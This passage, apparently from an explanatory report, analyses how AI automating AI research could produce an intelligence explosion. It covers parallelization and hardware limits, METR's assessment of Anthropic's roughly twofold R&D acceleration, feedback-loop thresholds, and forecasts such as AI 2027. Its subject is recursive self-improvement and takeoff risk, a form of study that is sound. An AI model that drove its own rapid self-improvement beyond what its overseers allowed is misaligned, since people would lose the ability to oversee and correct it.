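| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes a software intelligence explosion take two to three and a half times as long, but does not prevent it. The model leaves out improvements that need no new training run, such as better tools for an existing model, which would reduce the delay. But it also assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter. If a run needed some minimum number of corrections, only faster chips could shorten it beyond that point, and a software intelligence explosion happens without new chips.

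### Limits on parallel work

Like training, other steps in AI research have to wait for earlier ones. A researcher often needs the result of one experiment to decide what to try next, and a million researchers may have trouble dividing up the work. The growth models in the previous section allow for some duplicated effort, but they assume that adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast.

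Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, thinks that adding researchers cannot speed up progress without limit. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, install them, test them and then probably start again.

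Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning anything that lets people or AI systems divide up research, work on it at the same time and combine the results. Examples are an accurate simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once, or software that coordinates a team of AI agents. The effective amount of research is the smaller of the research inputs available and the amount this technology can put to use.

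What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth in effective research inputs, the limit makes no difference, and progress explodes whenever the usual models predict an explosion.
- If it falls behind research inputs but still more than makes up for the growing difficulty of research, progress explodes more slowly.
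- If it improves just fast enough to make up for that difficulty, growth may be faster than before automation, but it stays exponential and does not keep accelerating.

The differences between these cases can be small. Suppose r = 1.25 and extra researchers speed up discovery in proportion to their number, as long as they can all do useful work. If the number of AI researchers who can work usefully doubles each time efficiency doubles, each doubling of efficiency takes 13 per cent less time than the last. If that number rises by only 87 per cent, each doubling takes 7 per cent less time. At 74 per cent, every doubling takes equally long, so there is no acceleration. With r = 2, the number would need to rise by more than 41 per cent per doubling for acceleration to continue, which leaves much more room for delays.

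AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people in some ways. A new copy starts with everything its colleagues have learned, and copies can exchange code and experimental records without years of education. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain when AI systems replace human researchers. After that, the number of copies could still grow faster than the number of useful tasks. Copies that think alike also add less than varied ones. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

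Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI systems could also improve without more copies, by getting cleverer, developing better research judgement or becoming more varied in how they think. But he argues that the usual evidence cannot settle whether or when an explosion will happen, because almost nobody has studied how quickly parallelization technology improves. Researchers could study this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and a fixed amount of time, then measuring how many agents can work on it before adding more stops helping, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

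Any research that builds on its own results requires some waiting, but better AI can reduce it. A researcher with better judgement needs fewer rounds of experiments, and a more efficient method makes each round shorter. Acceleration would stop if these savings ran out, or if research needed more and more successive rounds as the easy ideas disappeared. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers and other inputs has usually been the greater constraint, so estimates of r based on past progress would probably not have revealed such a limit.

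### Chips, memory and power

Compute grows quickly, but the factories that make AI processors take years to build. The processors also need fast memory, which is made on separate production lines, because they sit idle when data arrives too slowly. A data centre needs enough electricity to run them all. If a company has 100,000 processors but memory for 80,000 and power for 60,000, it can run only 60,000.

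Davidson and colleagues divide the process by which AI could improve AI into three feedback loops, each with its own delay:

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone produces acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Methods, data and use of models | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | The design and quality of chips | Months to adapt factories, and many months to make enough chips | About 65% |
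| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

They call the probabilities very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. In this table, the slowest loop is also the most likely to accelerate. If robots can build chip factories and more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots' design adds to that. Software progress may not accelerate in the same way, because new ideas may get harder to find too quickly.

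Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but replacing the existing chips takes far longer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many new chips as already existed would take about a year, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months. A single company could get enough for its own training runs sooner by taking a larger share of the output, but the whole industry couldn't do this at once.

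The world has enough energy for AI computing to keep growing for several years. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimated that AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and that this share could perhaps rise 100-fold. If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year and electricity use per operation stays the same, AI would reach that level in just under four years. They also cite an estimate that chips of the current type could eventually do about 200 times as much work per unit of energy. Together, the larger share of electricity and the more efficient chips would allow 20,000 times as much computing, enough for about eight years of growth at the present rate.

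Such totals are of little use for identifying shortages in any particular year. Electricity in one country does not help a data centre in another, and a new power station or grid connection can take years. Companies can ease shortages somewhat by placing data centres near spare power, storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, or writing software that leaves fewer processors idle. An Interconnects post described computing power as very scarce at all the leading AI companies in 2025, with OpenAI regularly complaining about overloaded chips, but didn't specify whether processors, memory or electricity was hardest to get.

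None of these delays would slow a software intelligence explosion, but if software alone is not enough, progress has to wait for hardware. Davidson and colleagues give two reasons why the slowest steps in improving hardware still need not determine the overall speed. One is that AI will speed up the faster steps first, and the resulting progress will help shorten the slower ones. The other is that many of the slowest steps, such as basic research on materials, contribute only a small part of the improvement in chips.

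The second reason doesn't apply to building factories if the goal is to have many more chips. The first does, but its effect takes time. If the first generation of chip factories takes three years to build and each later generation takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, the construction times for an endless series add up to 15 years. In a version of this that Davidson and colleagues consider fairly plausible, AI progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as the delays get shorter.

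## What measurements inside AI companies show

Outsiders have to estimate the speed of AI research from released models, published accounts and prices. AI companies know how large each training run was, what their unreleased models can do, and how much work their AI agents do. In 2026, Anthropic let METR examine such data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is the most direct evidence so far on whether research speeds up when AI does more of it.

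### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

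The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all its evidence together, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project share this judgement.

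The confidence interval leaves out uncertainty about how to analyse the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is probably too low for Anthropic.

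A single jump could also raise the average rate. Scores rose sharply with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026. That spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to speak of an acceleration, because Mythos might simply reflect an unusually large amount of training compute. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three more models, which it has not released. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits the data quite well, while a jump alone does not.

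Including unreleased models noticeably changes the estimated acceleration. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in its documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the only change was a jump at Mythos.

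All these figures concern tasks whose results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones, since AI systems need only the former to speed up their own improvement. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open research questions would have gained little from a better score on well-specified problems without better judgement. METR also thinks its figure could be too high because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. The figure could also be too low, because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

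Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". The hidden evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine them.

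### Anthropic's own estimates

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests, which no longer measured further improvement.

The version that METR read was less clear-cut. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that that version's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the acceleration might plausibly have passed a factor of two overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators.

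Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two, although the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific importance. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Overall progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in the prospectus for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

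Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, believes that Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, finding it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

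### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute grew no faster than before, so everything else must have sped up by much more than a factor of 1.9. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 100 units of progress a year, 58 of them from training compute, as the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress implies. It now gains 190. If compute still supplies 58, the yearly gain from better methods, data and use of the models has risen from 42 to 132, a factor of 3.1. If compute's earlier share was 40 per cent, as the higher estimates of algorithmic progress suggest, the factor is 2.5.

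METR guesses that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, a figure Bot Mutiny describes as substantially uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and AI's contribution has grown since. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting them and makes few important contributions entirely on its own, though there are signs that this will soon change.

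AI systems may also be getting better at making research decisions, which people have so far kept for themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic of its models' and its researchers' decisions about how to continue a research project. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. However, choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than choosing the project.

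Training compute is also not the only compute that matters. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. When he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. He uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

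labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45,

where labour includes the work of AI systems.

AI would have to multiply Anthropic's effective labour by eight to make software progress 3.1 times as fast through labour alone. If research compute grows by the same factor as labour, each needs to be only 3.1 times as large. In that case, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, and compute for 45 per cent. If a fifth of the acceleration had other causes, as METR guesses, the additional labour from AI would account for 44 per cent of it.

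Whether to credit AI with the results of the extra compute depends on what is being asked. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made them more useful, the acceleration would have been much smaller without AI. But a software intelligence explosion has to happen on a fixed stock of chips, so it would not have the extra compute. METR's 80 per cent is therefore probably too high an estimate of what AI could have done without that compute. The size of the correction is uncertain, because Tadepalli starts from Anthropic's incentives and the company's figures for research compute are not public.

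METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. Even if it is right, a shortage of compute for experiments could limit Anthropic to twice its old pace without stopping progress. METR also thinks the lack of visible bottlenecks creates a significant risk of still faster acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for this.

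### Twelvefold productivity and twofold progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the benchmark scores show. In informal polls in October, those using the most capable internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double the figure staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, and the figure with Mythos Preview had been about four. Technical workers in a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite reported a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times.

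It is unclear what the employees meant by productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a straightforward reading of the fourfold figure, in which Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if all its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour. But an employee could sincerely report a fourfold gain and mean only that they now finish a routine program in a quarter of the time.

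Even if the answers are accurate, twelvefold productivity need not bring twelvefold progress. With Tadepalli's formula and no extra research compute, 12 times as much labour makes software progress 3.9 times as fast, because researchers have to wait for experiments. If training compute used to supply 58 per cent of progress and keeps growing at its old rate, total progress is 0.58 + 0.42 × 3.9, or 2.2 times as fast. If its share was 40 per cent, total progress is 2.8 times as fast. The limits on research compute and training compute would together be enough to explain almost all of the difference between what the staff report and what METR measured.

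With a fourfold gain, the same calculation gives progress 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as before, which is also well within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. The benchmark scores therefore cannot show whether employees have become four or twelve times as productive, so they do not make the twelvefold figure credible. The October answers also describe the newest model, whereas the scores cover a whole year, and staff had weaker models for most of it. Some of the newest model's benefit may not have reached any finished model yet.

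There are good reasons to suspect exaggeration. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had already objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a May review of an earlier company risk report. It objected because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and its own earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on productivity.

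Records of completed work avoid this problem but have others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI coding tools. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the true gain for researchers is still more than twofold, as long as the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For example, if a Cobb–Douglas formula gives coding a weight of one third in a researcher's output, eight times as much code doubles that output, because 8^(1/3) is 2. Kwa says others at METR disagree with him. AI-written code may well be longer than necessary, and people may ask for programs they would not previously have thought worth writing.

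Diminishing returns could also widen the gap. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI agents may quickly find the easy improvements to an algorithm and then achieve little more. A researcher whose agents test 12 times as many small changes could truthfully report a huge rise in output, though most of the extra changes would be worth less than the first.

More chips would lead to much more progress if employees are really 12 times as productive but lack compute for experiments, and to much less if they are three times as productive and overestimate it. The experiment described earlier, in which a company gives teams different amounts of AI labour and the same compute, would help distinguish these cases.

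### How strong the feedback loop is

A doubling of progress does not by itself mean that the acceleration sustains itself. In September 2026, before METR finished its assessment, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

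For the first, r, they assume that algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and experimental compute each grow about threefold a year. Research effort then grows as fast as efficiency, so r is 1.

The third number comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. Doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points, and multiplying it by ten adds 15. The score rises 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, so one per cent more compute adds 0.065 points. One per cent more efficiency is assumed to have the same effect.

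Nobody has a good measurement of the second number, the increase in research effort from one more ECI point. It must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, to satisfy the condition. At that value, a model that is one point better raises research effort by 15 per cent, which eventually makes algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient than they would otherwise have been and so adds one more point to the next model. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the new model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

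Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, this equals a factor of 4^(1/16), or 1.09, per point. At that rate, each point leads to only 0.56 of a further point, so the feedback would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain an acceleration.

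The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. Epoch AI estimated that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If we use that figure instead of threefold, and research effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, which is below a gain of 9 per cent. If r is only 0.5, the bottom of Forethought's range for a fixed stock of chips, the threshold is 31 per cent.

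The 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues say that the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and that better AI tends to raise research output by less than it raises people's productivity, since labour is only part of research. If labour supplies a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated from companies' spending, quadrupling the labour input raises total effort by a factor of only 1.6, or 3 per cent per ECI point.

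This correction may explain most of the difference from Ramez Naam's more sceptical estimate. Naam, who argued earlier that the difficulty of designing intelligence rules out a takeoff, claimed in 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger for one to happen. With labour supplying a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in staff productivity leaves the loop in Cunningham and colleagues' model 5.3 times too weak. If the staff's true gain was only twofold, the loop is 10.7 times too weak. The same model therefore gives Naam's range if one counts human productivity as one input among several and discounts what employees say about it. The remaining disagreement is about how much improvements in AI raise total research effort, the number with the least evidence behind it.

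### What METR's finding changes

Cunningham and colleagues held outside inputs such as chips and staff fixed in their calculation, but Anthropic's inputs keep growing. Suppose that growth would by itself add 15 ECI points a year. If each point of improvement in AI leads to 0.56 of another, those 15 points lead to 8.4 more, which lead to a further 4.7, and so on, until the total approaches 34 points a year. The feedback would make progress 2.3 times as fast, but the pace would then stay constant.

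A doubling is therefore roughly what their September estimate would lead one to expect, even though it puts the loop well below the threshold. If the pace has settled, one can also work backwards. A speed-up of S corresponds to a loop strength of 1 − 1/S, where a strength of 1 is enough for self-sustaining acceleration:

| Speed-up due to AI | Loop strength | How many times stronger it must become |
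|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 11 |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 1.4 | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 1.7 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| 1.9 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.5 |

If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration on the index, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and the loop would have to become 2.4 times as strong. Tadepalli's correction puts AI's share below half. In that case, AI made progress at most about 1.4 or 1.5 times as fast, and the loop would have to become at least three times as strong. Naam's figure, that the loop would have to become five to ten times as strong, would mean that AI has sped up progress by only 11 to 25 per cent. METR's central estimate counts against that, but the lower end of its range does not rule it out.

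The weakness of this calculation is that it assumes the pace has settled after only a year. If Anthropic's research is still adjusting to better AI, the loop is stronger than the table suggests. The pace would also double at some point during a self-sustaining acceleration, so a doubling doesn't rule one out. But the loop could be weaker than the table suggests if one unusually useful model, such as Mythos Preview, brought a burst of easy improvements that will soon run out.

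The loop may also be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each further point to grow, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Even taken at face value, the staff's reports do not yet place the loop above the threshold. Their reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the best model of October. If the threshold is 15 per cent per point, a doubling is enough only if the two models are no more than 4.5 points apart. dprkay reads METR's graph as showing growth of 29 points a year, which would put the models almost ten points apart if four months separate them. The gain is then about 7 per cent per point, even before allowing for exaggeration or for labour's limited share of research. But polls and a graph are weak evidence, and with an r of 2.1 the same 7 per cent would be at the threshold.

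Another year of the same measurements would be more informative. If Anthropic's chips and staff keep growing as before and progress stays at about twice its old pace, the loop is below the threshold. If progress keeps speeding up without faster growth in those inputs, the loop is probably above it. METR has already seen signs that some growth rates rose further in recent months, and lists them among the reasons its estimate may be too low.

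## How the choice of limiting factor changes forecasts

Forecasters who treat compute as the main limit may predict powerful AI within a few years or an intelligence explosion that fizzles out, depending on what they assume about the supply of chips. Suppose that an AI able to do all AI research needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If training compute grows 3.3-fold a year and methods stay the same, this takes 5.8 years. If better methods also triple efficiency every year, it takes three years. If the stock of chips is fixed, better methods alone would take 6.3 years at that rate, and probably longer, because researchers would have no extra compute for experiments.

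### Dates based on growing compute

Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* extrapolated the falling price of computation. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the human brain's computing power by about 2020, AI to reach human level by 2029, and a "Singularity" in 2045. He treated hardware as the limiting factor and assumed that the software would be ready in time, largely because researchers would have learned how the brain works. The 2029 prediction could still prove right, but AI has not developed the way he expected. Training compute has grown much faster than the price of computation has fallen, because companies have spent far more on chips, and the methods have come mainly from training networks on text.

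In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much compute the training would need by drawing comparisons with the brain, a human lifetime of learning and the whole of evolution. She then projected the price of compute, companies' willingness to pay and the efficiency of algorithms. In her model, the date depends on when enough training compute becomes affordable, and data and research judgement have no separate role. Her median estimate was about 2050.

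Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Ho and colleagues later estimated that it halved every eight months for language models. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years makes training 16 times as efficient, while halving every eight months makes it about 33,000 times as efficient. Part of that faster gain depended on larger training runs, so it would not all have been possible with a fixed supply of chips. In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040.

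In 2023, Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* added feedback from AI to the inputs that drive its progress. In this model, effective compute still determines what AI can do, but AI that can perform some research tasks speeds up both software and chip design, and its economic value attracts more investment. The tasks are complements, so those that AI cannot yet do limit the gains from automating the rest. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them. METR's finding that AI probably caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration fits the early part of this account, but it does not test whether AI would quickly become able to do the remaining tasks.

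### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, puts more weight on research labour. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's post on Astral Codex Ten, summarises the scenario: coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Another co-author, Eli Lifland, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that such a detailed scenario was bound to be less likely than a vague one.

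*AI 2027* forecasts the intelligence explosion by estimating how long human researchers would need to develop each more advanced AI without help, then dividing by how much AI speeds them up. Compute limits progress only weakly in this calculation. According to Forethought, the AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that a tenfold cut in their compute would slow them down by 40 per cent, which implies an elasticity of only about 0.22. The scenario's research supplement estimates that an AI as good as the best human coders would make software progress 5 times as fast, and one as good as the best researchers 417 times. If manufacturing's ceiling of 5.7 applied to AI research, a fivefold speedup would just be possible, but a 417-fold speedup would not.

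The group has since revised its dates in both directions. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that a new forecasting model in December 2025 put the "automated coder" in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, partly because it accounted for limits on power, data centres and chips. The automated coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

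In the model, effective compute determines when the automated coder arrives. Until recently, the forecasters estimated how much would be needed by extrapolating METR's time horizon. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

A simple version of the programmer method shows where the dates come from. Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles coding speed today, which is a gain of 1 if gain means the speed-up minus 1. He expects this gain to double every five months and puts the automated coder at a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 19. Getting there takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so a count starting in August 2026 ends in May 2028. If today's speed-up were only 1.04, which he considers roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

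All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. But all three extrapolate from years when compute grew very quickly, so a shortage of chips could make them all wrong. The full model partly allows for this by assuming that compute and human labour will grow more slowly in later years, as the AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader.

The August version also simulates the leading company's training run, since a better method has no effect until somebody trains a model with it. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland thinks that modelling data separately would delay the automated coder a little, because in the model, data improves in step with algorithms. But he expects the takeoff after that to be faster than the model predicts, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His colleague Brendan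 Halstead worries that some research steps have to be done in sequence, and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that this makes the takeoff last at least six months. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

In the same update, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*. After METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, Zvi Mowshowitz put progress several months ahead of the scenario. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. This assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the recent ones. If AI has so far taken over the work easiest to check, automation will slow before it reaches 100 per cent.

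### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Thomas Houlden's August 2025 model for Forethought starts after full automation and keeps compute fixed. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that software improvements alone would then produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that they would produce more than ten. A year of progress means the progress made in a typical recent year, and they assume that compute and software each contributed half of it. With compute fixed, software therefore has to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one, and 20 times as fast to produce ten.

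Davidson and Houlden model a laboratory that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much labour. Software progress speeds up much less than that because compute for experiments stays the same. If labour and compute count equally, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace of progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made many of the easy improvements.

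What happens next depends on r, the returns to research. Each doubling of software takes

2^(q(1/r − 1))

times as long as the last, where q is the elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to the number of researchers working side by side. At their medians, q = 0.3 and r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time. The acceleration is mild, and r falls towards zero as software approaches its limits, which they put 6 to 16 years of recent progress away. The initial jump therefore matters a great deal. An eightfold speed-up that merely held steady for a year would bring four years of progress.

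Fixed compute also lowers their estimate of r. They start with 1.4, a figure from computer vision, and raise it to 4 to include greater capability and improvements after a model's initial training. They then cut it to 3 because experimental compute no longer grows, and to 1.7 because researchers no longer get larger machines that open up unexplored methods. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 because people and weaker AI will have used up the easy ideas by 2030. Without the two cuts for fixed compute, the same proportional final cut would leave r at about 2.8.

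The forecast's largest assumption about compute is that its elasticity of substitution with labour is exactly 1, which puts no ceiling on the pace of research. With manufacturing's ceiling of 5.7 times, even unlimited labour would bring at most 2.85 years of progress in a year, and the headline probability would fall from 60 per cent to zero. With a ceiling of 32 times, a thousand times as much labour would make research about ten times as fast, enough for five years of progress in a year if ideas did not get harder to find. The headline probability therefore depends on whether there is a ceiling and how high it is, which existing data cannot settle.

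Other changes to the model matter less. Allowing for retraining time leaves both probabilities almost the same. A version in which automation arrives gradually raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32 per cent, though it also uses more favourable values for the returns and the distance to the limits. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

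Even the milder outcome would be dramatic. Three years of progress at recent rates is a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute, and six years is a million-fold increase. By an estimate from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, six years of progress could turn 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times as fast as before.

### Doing more tasks and doing them cheaply

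A laboratory might also set off a software intelligence explosion before AI can do all of the lab's research. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) examines this possibility with a fixed supply of chips. He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Both have to improve fast enough. If capability lags, the tasks left to people hold back research, and if efficiency lags, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so the effective number of AI researchers does not grow.

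Tadepalli estimated the growth in capability from the 96 tasks on which METR measures time horizons. He used the time people need for each task to calculate that every doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. With the growth from better software alone, AI is taking over tasks about 3.5 times as fast as an explosion requires. This estimate could be too high, because a set of tasks with clear endings probably includes too little research whose results take months to judge.

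Efficiency is much closer to the threshold, which it passes if it doubles more than once for each doubling of research labour. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year while the number of researchers has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives an estimate of 1.07 doublings, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.5.

Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this figure reflects only the spread of published estimates and is not the probability of an explosion. In another 37 per cent of the draws, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

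Compute in this model means only the chips that run AI researchers. The paper acknowledges that experimental compute "appears nowhere in the model", and including it could change the result. If experiments account for half of research effort and the compute used for them has grown 3.3-fold a year, the correction described earlier for estimates that count only researchers lowers the figure of 1.07 to about 0.45 when the number of chips is fixed. That is well below the threshold, unless better software also reduces the compute that experiments need.

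The model also has people doing some of the work however good AI becomes, so it cannot describe what happens after full automation. It counts an AI with better research judgement than any person only as a more efficient worker, whereas in *AI 2027* such judgement drives the fastest part of the explosion.

### One laboratory under three assumptions

An invented laboratory shows how much depends on the treatment of compute. Its algorithmic efficiency has been doubling every eight months. It then automates its research and stops adding chips. Research at first goes four times as fast, so the next doubling of whatever AI is improving takes two months. Each further doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last, which corresponds to an r of 1.2. There are three possible assumptions about what limits the laboratory:

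- **Labour replaces compute freely.** Whenever efficiency doubles, the chips run twice as many AI researchers and research goes twice as fast.
- **Research speed has a ceiling.** More AI researchers can raise the speed of research to 5.7 times the old level but no further. The laboratory reaches this ceiling after the first doubling.
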